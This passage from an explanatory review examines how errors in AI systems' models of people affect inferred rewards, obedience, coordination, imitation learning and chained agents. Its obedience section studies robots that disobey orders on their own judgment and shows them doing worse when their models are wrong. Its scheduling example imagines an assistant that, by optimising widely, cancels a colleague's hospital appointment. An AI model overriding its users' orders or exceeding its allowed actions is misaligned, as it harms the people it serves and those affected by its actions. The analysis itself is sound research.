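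*Human irrationality* (2021) has a similar example in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which a person moves between squares. The person looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward without considering a larger, more distant one. A system that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In the study's simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Someone's biases can even make their preferences easier to infer if the system knows what the biases are.

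Hong and colleagues construct a person whose goals the system gets badly wrong even though its human model is almost perfect. They take the actions recorded in the data, such as particular steering angles, and change the person's probability of choosing actions within an extremely narrow band around each one. The bands are too narrow to add much to the overall difference between the person and the model, but they determine the inferred reward because the inference uses only the recorded actions. The squared error in the reward can then exceed half of the largest squared distance between any two rewards the system considers possible.

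Real people are unlikely to be biased at exactly the angles someone happened to record. The paper's more reassuring result limits the reward error to a multiple of the human model's error, but that limit can be too loose to be useful.

Hong and colleagues work out how large the human model's error can be when people are short-sighted. It is at most

2|A|R / ((1 − g)(1 − h)) × |g − h|,

where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and g and h are the weights that the model and the person give to each future step relative to the one before it. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, g at 0.99 and h at 0.9, the limit is 900. For comparison, if a person always took the same action and the model picked among the five at random, the error on this scale would be only 1.6. The guarantee is therefore nearly empty when the model plans far ahead.

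The paper's experiments came out much better than these limits. In three gridworlds, where the simulated person was either short-sighted or overconfident about controlling their movements, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards real human play, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily. This is encouraging, but the system had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and most human preferences are harder to describe.

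### When a robot with a wrong model should obey

A system that has inferred someone's preferences may receive an order that conflicts with them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step. The robot can follow the order, or it can estimate what the person values from all the orders so far and act on that estimate.

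If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the second policy does at least as well as obedience on average, and sometimes better. The robot learns more slowly from people who make more mistakes, but the policy's advantage eventually becomes larger with them. However, the robot can only benefit from its own judgment if it sometimes disobeys, which becomes a problem when its model is wrong.

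Some errors are harmless. A robot that uses the most likely estimate of a person's values takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how noisy the person's choices are, because the mistake multiplies every estimated value by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. The theoretically optimal robot, which also uses its prior beliefs about what people value, is less robust than this simpler one because the same mistake can change its actions.

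Leaving out something the person cares about is much worse. Suppose the scheduling assistant describes each meeting time by two features, and its three options score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting of the two features makes the middle option better than both of the others. If the user orders the middle option because of something the assistant's model leaves out, such as when her child's school closes, the assistant will treat the order as a mistake and never follow it. In the paper's simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the fully obedient ones.

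Milli and colleagues use this pattern to build a check. A robot that uses the most likely estimate should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, if its model contains the right features. So the robot obeys its first ten orders and records how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it had seen. If that number is low, it keeps obeying. In simulation, the check improved results when features were missing and did no long-term harm when they weren't. But the simulated people were noisily rational and made each decision independently of earlier ones. Someone with a systematic bias could mislead the robot in ways that the study didn't test.

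### A cooperative game

The harm from a wrong human model also depends on what the person is trying to achieve. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an AI agent assumes its opponent will make the best move and expects 3 points. The opponent makes a worse move, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent makes a move that will earn 8 points if its partner also chooses well. The partner doesn't, and they get 1, the worst possible result. The agent overestimates the human in both games, but it scores less than it expected only in the cooperative one, where it depends on the human's help.

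The researchers then tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering onion soup. They compared agents trained only with other AI agents with one trained with a learned model of human players. The model was basic because it was learned from about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen layout.

The agents trained with other agents did very well together but much worse with a simulated human. In one kitchen, they had learned to use only the top pot, so they stood waiting for a soup while the human filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model did considerably better. With 60 real participants, it beat the others in three of the five layouts and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The human model predicted real players much less accurately than simulated ones, but was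 still useful. Real players learned to work around the other agents' habits, which probably narrowed the gap.

A planning algorithm was more sensitive to errors in its human model. It did well with an exact model of its simulated partner, but with a slightly wrong model it got stuck in loops, and the results could be much worse than with no human model at all. This may be because the planner used a human model that always did the same thing in the same situation, so a wrong expectation could repeat indefinitely. The other agent had practised with a partner whose actions varied. The same human data could therefore lead to a mild or a severe failure, depending on the method that used it.

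Later studies have varied the partners that agents practise with. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes more work. An agent that had trained with many partners, all of whom made onion soup, spoiled the human's plan. This is the missing-feature problem again, and training with more partners who made onion soup would not have solved it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens during training. When paired with simulated humans in the five original layouts, the resulting agents did better than those trained with earlier methods. This advantage may shrink with real people, since Carroll and colleagues found smaller differences with them than with simulated humans.

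### Wrong models that led to good actions

A wrong prediction can also lead to a good action. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) simulated a self-driving car with slow trucks ahead of it in two of three lanes. To make good progress, the car had to move into the free lane in front of a human driver, who would slow down to make room. The paper compared two kinds of model of the driver. One assumed that the driver pursued goals such as avoiding collisions and making progress, and learned how much each goal mattered. The other was a neural network that learned to predict the driver's actions without any such assumptions.

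The neural network started with data from a person driving alone, so it predicted that the driver wouldn't react, and the car waited for the driver to pass. Collecting more data on the road didn't help, because the car never tried to merge, so it never observed a driver making room. The network caught up only when the researchers gave it examples of successful merges.

The researchers then changed the simulated driver to violate the goal-based model's assumptions. Some drivers had blind spots, some looked only one step ahead, and one was aggressive and tried to stay in front. The goal-based model still led to good results, partly by luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the car merged in front. With a correct prediction, the car would have stayed behind, because its planner looked only a short distance ahead. Merging earned more reward over the whole drive,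 so the error in the human model made up for the planner's short horizon.

The result depends heavily on the task and on a reward that favoured progress. In another setting, the same two errors could add up. Swamy and colleagues had previously tried a task in which the car approached a driver from behind to get them to move over. Almost any prediction, right or wrong, led to the correct plan. Measuring only the accuracy of the human model would have revealed little about how well the car drove in either task.

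*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) defines a simple human model as equivalent to a more realistic one if both lead to the same best policy for an AI coach, even if they predict different behaviour. The coach helps someone keep up with something unpleasant, such as physiotherapy. At each step, it can make the task feel less of a burden, encourage the person to think about the future, or do nothing. In the simple model, called a chainworld, the person moves along a line towards recovery and may give up on the way.

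For example, the chainworld can't represent an intervention that backfires, but it can represent one that has no effect. The best policy in both cases is not to use the intervention, so the coach still does the right thing even though the model is wrong about the person.

The researchers also tested 12 kinds of error for which they had no such guarantee. When the errors were mild, the coach with the chainworld did better than all five alternatives in 9 of the 12 tests. The table gives some of the coach's scores in its sixth attempt with each simulated person, next to those of the best alternative. Scores closer to zero are better.

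| How the person differs from the model | Mild: chainworld | Mild: best alternative | Severe: chainworld | Severe: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their patience varies from day to day | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| They don't always choose the best action | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| The model misjudges how close they are to giving up | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| The model misjudges how close they are to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

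In the first three rows, the chainworld loses its advantage as the errors grow, until it is roughly level with the alternatives or slightly behind them. In the last row, even a mild error makes it perform worse than the alternatives. The coach bases its decisions on how far the person has come, so an error there affects every decision. Nofshin and colleagues tested one kind of error at a time, on simulated people who could reach their goal with ideal coaching. They didn't test how several errors combine.

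### What separates mild failures from severe ones

A prediction error matters when it changes the order of the best-looking actions, but even then it does little harm if those actions are about equally good. The harm therefore doesn't depend only on the size of the error.

A severe failure requires an available action that is much worse than the model predicts, and something that leads the system to choose it. Searching over many options does this, because search tends to select actions that the model overestimates. A feature missing from the model does too, because the system will keep choosing the same wrong action however much data it collects. A plan that depends on another person's cooperation carries a further risk, because it may be worthless if they don't do their part, even if it would be excellent otherwise.

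The scheduling assistant could fail in either way with the same human model. If it can only choose among twenty free slots in its user's calendar, its worst mistake is an inconvenient meeting. Suppose its developers then let it rearrange other people's calendars too, and it searches for the arrangement with the highest predicted value to the user. Its options now include cancelling a colleague's hospital appointment, and the training data contains no ratings of anything like that. A test on ordinary requests would show the same accuracy as before.

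## How errors grow when one model is used repeatedly

The 2ε limit on the harm from a wrong prediction applies to a single decision. A driverless car or a chatbot makes hundreds of decisions in a row with the same model, and each one changes the situation in which the model makes its next prediction. The clearest results on how errors then grow come from imitation, where a system takes the action it predicts a person would take.

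### From one slip to the next

Suppose a car learns to steer by copying a careful driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the training images show the road from there. The model's first error may be tiny, such as steering one degree too far left. The camera then records the road from slightly left of centre, and the training data contains few images like that. The model's next prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong, which can take the car to a position that is even rarer in the data. The driver would have steered back, but because the driver rarely drifts, the data contains few examples of how to do so.

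The system's own actions cause this distribution shift. A test on recorded drives will not reveal it, because the driver's actions, rather than the system's, determined what the camera saw next.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how much worse an imitator can do than the person it imitates. Let ε be the share of steps on which the imitator's action differs from the person's, measured in the situations that the person meets, and suppose that the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the imitator's expected total loss exceeds the person's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the first mistake could happen at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and it can increase the loss on up to T steps.

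For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This is also the largest loss possible over 100 steps, so the guarantee rules out no outcome. If each error added a loss of 1 and had no effect on later steps, the expected extra loss would be Tε, or 1.

The table also includes a case between these two, in which the imitator has a 1% chance of a first slip at each step and never recovers, so every later step also adds 1 to the total.

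| Steps | Errors don't affect later steps (Tε) | No recovery after the first slip | Upper limit (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 100 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the total error when there is no recovery. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example of this quadratic growth in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. With a 1% error rate, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. A model that is supposed to alternate between 0 and 1 would behave this way, since one slip puts it out of step until a second slip corrects it.

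### Asking the person about the imitator's mistakes

More recordings of good driving do little to help, because they show the same situations again. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects data from the situations that the imitator gets itself into:

1. The person performs the task, and the developers train an imitator on the recording.
2. The imitator performs the task, mistakes included.
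3. The person marks what they would have done in each situation that the imitator reached.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new imitator and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the training data covers the situations the imitator is likely to reach. The limit on the extra cost is then about uTε, which grows in proportion to T. Here ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over straight afterwards. If u is 3, the limit for 100 steps at a 1% error rate is 3, compared with 100 before.

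The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. A person can quickly correct a car that has drifted half a metre, so u is small. When one action can ruin the rest of the task, such as driving off a cliff, u is as large as T and the limit is T²ε again. The imitator must also copy the person in a wider range of situations than before, so its error rate may well be higher than the one measured on the original recordings.

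Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. An imitator trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen. With a method from the 2010 paper, which gradually mixes learned policies with the person's, the kart still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

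In a Super Mario game, the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck. DAgger again did better, because its data came to include positions where Mario was stuck.

The gain was much smaller when the researchers applied DAgger to reading handwritten words one letter at a time, with accuracy rising from 83.6% to 85.5%. The previous letter's prediction was only a small part of the model's input, which also included an image of the current letter, so one wrong prediction had little effect on the rest of the word. Errors compound faster when a model's last output determines more of its next input.

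### How much the length of the task matters

DAgger needs a person who will keep answering questions, which is often expensive or impossible. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) ask whether DAgger is needed as often as the T²ε limit suggests. They study behaviour cloning, which trains a model once on recordings of an expert, without asking the expert any questions.

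The T²ε limit takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues work out how low the error rate gets with n recordings. In the standard analysis, the expected loss is at most about

R × T × log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest total reward for the whole task and |Π| is the number of policies that the imitator could have learned. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) In their analysis, T disappears:

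R × log|Π| / n.

The improvement comes from training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model more the less probability it gave to the expert's action, and from analysing each recording as a whole. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a run is at most a constant times log|Π| / n. The imitator loses at most R in a run with a departure and nothing in any other run. If log|Π| is 10 and there are 1,000 recordings, the chance of a departure is around 1%, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. The first departure can still lead to further errors, but a longer task doesn't make it more likely, because each recording also contains more steps to learn from.

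This result depends on several conditions. The true policy must be one the imitator can learn, which is never the case for a misspecified model. The total reward must not grow with the task's length T, or the loss grows in proportion to T. The imitator must also use the same rule at every step, because learning a separate rule for each step makes the loss depend on T again.

For predictions of people, the most doubtful condition is that the expert always acts the same way, because people vary. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert's actions are partly random and there is a reward at every step, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the task's length. If mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that DAgger requires, the number grows only in proportion to the length.

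The experiments agree with the theory. An imitator of a simulated walking robot lost about the same share of the reward on long walks as on short ones, and an imitator in an Atari game did slightly better on longer runs. Performance in a simplified text-generation task also depended little on length, though the results were more mixed. The experts in the walking and game tasks were trained AI agents, so these experiments don't show how well the result holds for human demonstrators.

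### Why continuous actions are harder

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that the imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or the forces in a robot's joints. A deviation that grows by 10% at each step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

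Errors can compound exponentially even when the task looks easy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) restates the result in two parts, both of which assume a stable expert that would recover from small disturbances. The first part covers systems that are stable without any control, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance fades by itself. For some tasks in these systems, an imitator that reacts smoothly to the current situation at every step will still compound its errors exponentially. The second part covers systems that need constant correction, like a robot balancing on two legs. For some tasks in these systems, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings avoids exponential growth in errors.

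The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different errors. Foster and colleagues put an upper limit on the chance that the imitator departs from the expert at all. This makes sense when there is a short list of actions, since a model can learn to brake exactly when the driver brakes. But its steering angle will be off by a fraction of a degree at nearly every step, so a limit on the chance of any departure is useless. The T²ε limit fails for the same reason, since ε is close to 1 if every inexact angle counts as an error. With continuous actions, the important question is whether small deviations shrink or grow, which depends on the physical system and on how the imitator reacts to them.

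The more favourable theory therefore applies to a language model choosing the next word, or a scheduling assistant choosing among twenty free slots, provided that the theory's other conditions hold. The exponential result is the concern when steering a car or copying how a person moves, but it describes the worst case, and errors will grow more slowly in many real tasks.

### Action chunking and noise injection

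Zhang and colleagues explain why two practices already used by roboticists reduce compounding. Neither requires asking the expert more questions after training.

In action chunking, the imitator predicts a sequence of actions from the current situation and carries out several of them before looking again. This can limit compounding errors in a system that is stable by itself. Small deviations in such a system fade if nothing disturbs them, but an imitator that reacts at every step can keep enlarging them with slightly wrong corrections. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the imitator's error over the whole task is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's recordings, however long the task is. The chunks needn't be very long, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability and how strongly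 the policies react to changes in the situation.

They tested this on a simulated robot arm that hangs up a tool, training on 50 or 100 recordings. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. Predicting long sequences but using only the first action of each helped much less, so most of the benefit came from taking new observations less often. Success fell again when the chunks became too long, with 32 actions taking about a second and a half. The arm suited the method because the model chose target positions and a separate fast controller kept the arm on course. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller.

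Noise injection suits systems like that one. While the expert performs the task, the developers add small random disturbances to its actions and record the action the expert intended in each situation. The recordings then show the expert recovering from small deviations. The method resembles DAgger, except that the disturbances are random and the developers collect all the data before training the imitator.

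Zhang and colleagues prove that this method's error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. The proof assumes that the expert recovers from small disturbances and that both the expert's policy and the system respond smoothly to small changes. Half of the recordings must also be free of noise, or the imitator may learn to recover from disturbances without learning exactly what to do when there are none.

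In 300-step tests on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger or better. Fairly large disturbances worked best, up to a point. However, the developers had to record the intended actions, and training on the disturbed actions instead was catastrophic at the highest noise level.

The experts in these tests were AI policies that always acted the same way in the same situation. A human demonstrator might instead react to the disturbances by slowing down or gripping the controls harder, and the recordings would then show how people cope with a faulty machine. Randomly disturbing a driver's steering on a public road would also be too dangerous. Zhang and colleagues note that uniform random noise may be undesirable for robots that do delicate work.

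### Language models that read their own errors

A language model predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, so it is also an imitator whose output affects the situations it faces later. If its accuracy per step stayed constant, small improvements in that accuracy would allow much longer tasks. A model that is right on 99% of steps would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that is right on 99.9% would have the same chance of completing about 693.

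Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that accuracy per step doesn't stay constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one error didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

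Accuracy still fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at a later turn. The models made more errors when the earlier turns contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that models trained to continue text tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models completed longer tasks but still showed the effect. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected.

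User simulators also read their own earlier replies. A simulated customer who is too polite in the first message might stay too polite partly because of that message. But the experiment used simple sums, and a simulated customer may behave differently.

### Where simulated users depart from real ones

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones at different points in a session, using 89 recordings of people working with AI coding agents, which write and change software on request. A developer who wants to try a new agent on the same work can't just resend the recorded messages, because each one responds to something the old agent did. For example, a user's objection that the old agent saved its changes too early makes no sense if the new agent waited.

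The SWE-WhatIf simulator works from a list of the outcomes the user wanted, the tests for whether the agent has achieved them, and the circumstances in which the user asked for each. Kim and colleagues compared it with three other simulators. SWE-Together follows a script of the user's recorded messages, with a condition for sending each. SWE-Interact plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time, and a "goal-prompted" simulator receives only the list of outcomes and tests.

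In one test, each simulator wrote a single reply after reading the real conversation so far. In another, it wrote three replies in a row, so its second and third replies followed its own earlier ones instead of the user's. A language model rated from 0 to 100 how closely the replies matched the real ones.

| Simulator | Content, one reply | Content, three replies | Style, one reply | Style, three replies |
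|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.5 | 42.7 | 57.0 | 47.2 |
| SWE-Together | 49.0 | 39.1 | 53.7 | 41.7 |
| SWE-Interact | 36.3 | 40.0 | 33.6 | 22.8 |
| Goal-prompted | 36.6 | 42.2 | 16.1 | 7.4 |

Every simulator's average of content and style was lower with three replies, as compounding would produce. But content improved for the two weaker simulators. The rating model scored the three replies together, so it may have credited a request that came one message early or late. The three-reply test also left out the shortest sessions, and the agent's messages came from the recording, so a strange reply couldn't affect the agent's later messages. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that the simulators' errors compound.

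In the full replays with new agents, the goal-prompted simulator erred mostly in the first half, by asking for things before the real user had. SWE-Interact tended to ask for extra work in the middle. Throughout the session, SWE-Together accepted what the agent did, or told it to carry on, where the real user had stepped in. It did this at least once in 96.1% of its replays, compared with 5.6% for SWE-WhatIf. SWE-Together's script had no suitable message once the new agent left the recorded path, much as the imitator in the racing game had no example of steering back from the edge.

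SWE-WhatIf made fewer errors overall, and they were spread across the session, which is better than a steady increase. However, a language model labelled the errors, and its labels agreed only fairly well with those of one researcher. In 52.2% of replays, the simulator still asked for work that the real user never requested. When 16 people read replays of their own sessions, with up to three simulated replies in each, they marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them and 13% as not. Three participants said the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go.

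### When people adapt to the predictions

So far, the person has stayed the same while the imitator drifted. But people also respond to the systems that predict them, and developers later retrain those systems on the changed behaviour. Suppose the scheduling assistant predicts how long meetings will last and books that much time. People tend to fill the time they have, so suppose also that a meeting lasts 15 minutes plus half the time booked. If the assistant starts by booking an hour, meetings last 45 minutes. After retraining, it books 45 minutes and meetings last 37.5. With further retraining, the booking settles at 30 minutes.

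The assistant's predictions are then exactly right, but partly because the assistant influences what it predicts. Their accuracy doesn't show whether people would have been happier with 20-minute meetings.

If people responded more strongly, retraining might never settle, with each round correcting the last error and causing a larger one. Suppose that meetings lasted 15 minutes plus 1.2 times the time booked. If the model booked 60 minutes, the meeting would last 87. After retraining, the model would book 87 minutes and the meeting would last 119. After another round, it would book 119 minutes and the meeting would last 158.

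Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general condition for retraining to settle down:

s < γ / β.

Here, s is how far people's behaviour can shift when the model changes by one unit. β measures how strongly a change in the data can alter the direction in which training pushes the model, and γ measures how sharply the training loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. A shift of one unit in behaviour can therefore move the retrained model by at most β/γ. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most sβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if s is below γ/β. For the scheduling assistant, trained on squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition holds when s is 0.5 and fails when s is 1.2.

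The stable model is the best fit to the behaviour it causes. Another model might cause behaviour that is easier to predict, or better for the people involved, and retraining won't necessarily find it. Perdomo's team shows that if people respond only weakly to the model, the stable model is close to the one with the lowest loss after they have responded. However, a low prediction loss doesn't guarantee a good result for people.

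The proof also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere around it, which is generally untrue of neural networks. Developers would also struggle to check the condition, because they can't tell from data collected under one version of a system how people would respond to another. To estimate s, they have to change the system and observe what people do.

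## How errors grow when several human models are chained

When a model acts repeatedly, its mistakes affect its later inputs. In a pipeline, mistakes from earlier stages also affect the inputs to each stage.

### Three stages at 95%

The scheduling assistant infers what its user wants, predicts how the colleague will answer, and then predicts whether the user would approve of sending the invitation without asking. Suppose that each of the three models is right 95% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that any error spoils the result. The chance that everything goes right is

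0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857,

or 85.7%. The assistant therefore goes wrong on about one request in seven, although each model is wrong on only one in twenty. A chain of ten such models would be right 60% of the time.

If the errors aren't independent, the chain's success rate can be anywhere from 85%, when the models never fail on the same request, to 95%, when they always fail together. Correlated errors can therefore make the chain fail less often when a single error is enough to spoil the result. They do harm when a later stage is supposed to catch an earlier stage's mistakes.

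A single error often doesn't make the whole chain fail. If the first model infers that the user wants to meet before Thursday, when Friday would also have worked, a meeting on Tuesday still suits her. If the second model misjudges the colleague's answer, the colleague can suggest another time. An error in the third model may only lead the assistant to ask an unnecessary question, and the user can then correct the other two models.

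*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems of several AI agents, calculates how much such repairs help. It considers n agents that do separate parts of a task and make independent errors, where any uncaught error spoils the whole task. The task then fails at most n times as often as a single agent does. (The scheduling assistant's 14.3% failure rate is 2.9 times each model's 5%.) If a central checker catches a share d of the errors, each error survives with probability 1 − d, so the limit falls to n(1 − d). A checker that caught 60% of each model's errors would reduce the assistant's failures from 14.3% of requests to 5.9%, as would raising the accuracy of all three models to 98%.

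### Whether errors shrink or grow along the chain

Counting failures treats a meeting that is five minutes too long like one on the wrong day. To follow the size of an error instead, let e(k) be the error after stage k. Then

e(k) = g × e(k−1) + ε,

where ε is the new error that each stage adds and g is how strongly a stage magnifies the error it receives. The first stage receives no error, so e(1) = ε. The table uses an ε of 0.02.

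| Number of stages | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 2.27 |

Suppose each model in a chain multiplies the error it receives by g and adds an error of its own, ε. When g is below 1, the total error never exceeds ε / (1 − g), however long the chain is. With an ε of 0.02 and a g of 0.5, that limit is 0.04. When g is 1, the total grows by ε at each stage. When g is above 1, it grows exponentially, and the earliest models contribute the most. In a five-stage chain with an ε of 0.02 and a g of 1.5, the first model's error accounts for 0.10 of the final 0.26. With a g of 0.5, it accounts for about 0.001 of the final 0.039.

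The value of g depends largely on what evidence a stage has besides the previous stage's output. The handwriting reader in the DAgger experiments had an image of the current letter, so a mistake about the previous letter did little harm. The language model in the consent predictor also had the user's earlier decisions, but it still tended to follow wrong recommendations, which suggests a higher g.

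A stage magnifies an error when a small change in its input leads to a very different output. Suppose the user wants a 45-minute meeting, the first model infers an hour, and the colleague's only free slot this week is 45 minutes long. The assistant then proposes a time next week, and a 15-minute error has become a delay of several days. With a colleague who had more free time, the same error might have wasted only 15 minutes. So g varies with the input. Developers can estimate it by altering a stage's input slightly and measuring how much the output changes, but an average over many trials can hide the few inputs where the output changes a lot.

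The formula also assumes that all the errors push in the same direction. If they are random and independent, they partly cancel. The typical error after five stages is then 0.04 instead of 0.10 when g is 1, and 0.13 instead of 0.26 when g is 1.5. Language models that stand in for people tend to be too agreeable and too rational, so a chain of them may come closer to the larger figures.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a similar threshold for teams of language-model agents. In its mathematical model, a single error can spread rapidly once a measure of how strongly the agents influence each other exceeds 1. The study also planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. When the agents worked in a chain, the share rose in steps as the error passed from one to the next. These agents weren't predicting people, though,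 and the study counted how many repeated the error, whereas g measures how much an error grows.

### Why a chain can do worse than its stages suggest

The 95% figures for the scheduling assistant come from testing each model separately. Such tests can make the chain look better than it is, for at least three reasons.

A stage trained on data from real people receives another model's predictions when it is in use. The assistant's second model learned from proposals that users had written themselves, which included hints about what was urgent and what could wait. In the chain, it reads proposals that the first model wrote. Even when their content is right, their wording may be unlike anything in its training data. If this lowered the accuracy of the second and third models from 95% to 90%, the chain would be right only 77% of the time.

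Developers can reduce this problem by training each stage on the output of the stage before it, much as DAgger trains an imitator on the situations its own actions lead to. They then have to repeat the training whenever they change an earlier stage. Otherwise, improving the first model could make the whole assistant worse, because the second model was fitted to the old one's output.

Selection is another reason. Suppose the colleague would accept 2 of the 20 free slots, and the second model is right about 95% of slots, whether good or bad. On average, it correctly marks 1.9 of the good slots as acceptable and wrongly marks 0.9 of the 18 bad ones. If the assistant proposes one of the marked slots, the colleague will refuse about a third of the time. The model is still 95% accurate over all the slots, but the later steps use only the ones it marked, which include many of its mistakes. This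 is the optimiser's curse again, but here one stage makes the errors and another selects them.

Stages built on the same language model may also share errors. Suppose one model checks another, and each errs on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, the checker misses 5% of the first model's errors, so an error escapes in 0.25% of all cases. But if the checker makes the same mistake in 60% of the cases where the first model is wrong, an error escapes in 3% of all cases, which is 12 times as many. A check by a similar model can therefore add much less protection than one would expect from its accuracy.

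A later stage can also repeat an error it wouldn't have made alone. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models working one after another reached almost total consensus and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. It argues that capable models give more persuasive reasons, which makes the next model more likely to defer to them. If so, using a better model at every stage could make each stage more accurate but make the chain worse at correcting the errors that remain. Using unrelated models would reduce shared misconceptions but might do little to stop later models from deferring to earlier ones.

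Seshadri and colleagues suggest that closely matched models may give more stable results. They ran τ-bench customer-service tests on a GPT-4o agent with four different models playing the customer, three times each. The agent's success rate varied least between runs when GPT-4o also played the customer, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 for the other models. Three runs are too few to be sure, and stable results can still be wrong about how people behave.

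### Measurements from teams of AI agents

Few studies have directly measured how errors grow through a chain of human models. The best-known figures for error amplification come from agents that do ordinary work such as financial analysis and programming. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It reports that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, and teams with a central coordinator 4.4 times.

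These numbers are estimates of how much extra computation resulted from failures of coordination, based on the agents' recorded work. They don't mean that the independent teams failed 17 times as often. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* repeats the numbers next to its own limit on failure rates, but the two quantities aren't comparable.

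The differences in failure rate were small. Kim and colleagues report that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Across all six benchmarks, the independent teams failed on an average of 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single-agent rate, and the centrally coordinated teams failed on 53.7%, about the same as a single agent. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance once the analysis controlled for the other measures of coordination.

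The agents in the independent teams worked in parallel, so these teams weren't chains either. The last step joined their answers without comparing them. Teams that checked answers through a coordinator or a round of debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The reduction was greatest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to structured numerical answers that are easy to verify. The same 22.7% reduction would lower the scheduling assistant's failure rate from 14.3% to about 11%, but its predictions about people would probably be harder to check than a company's accounts.

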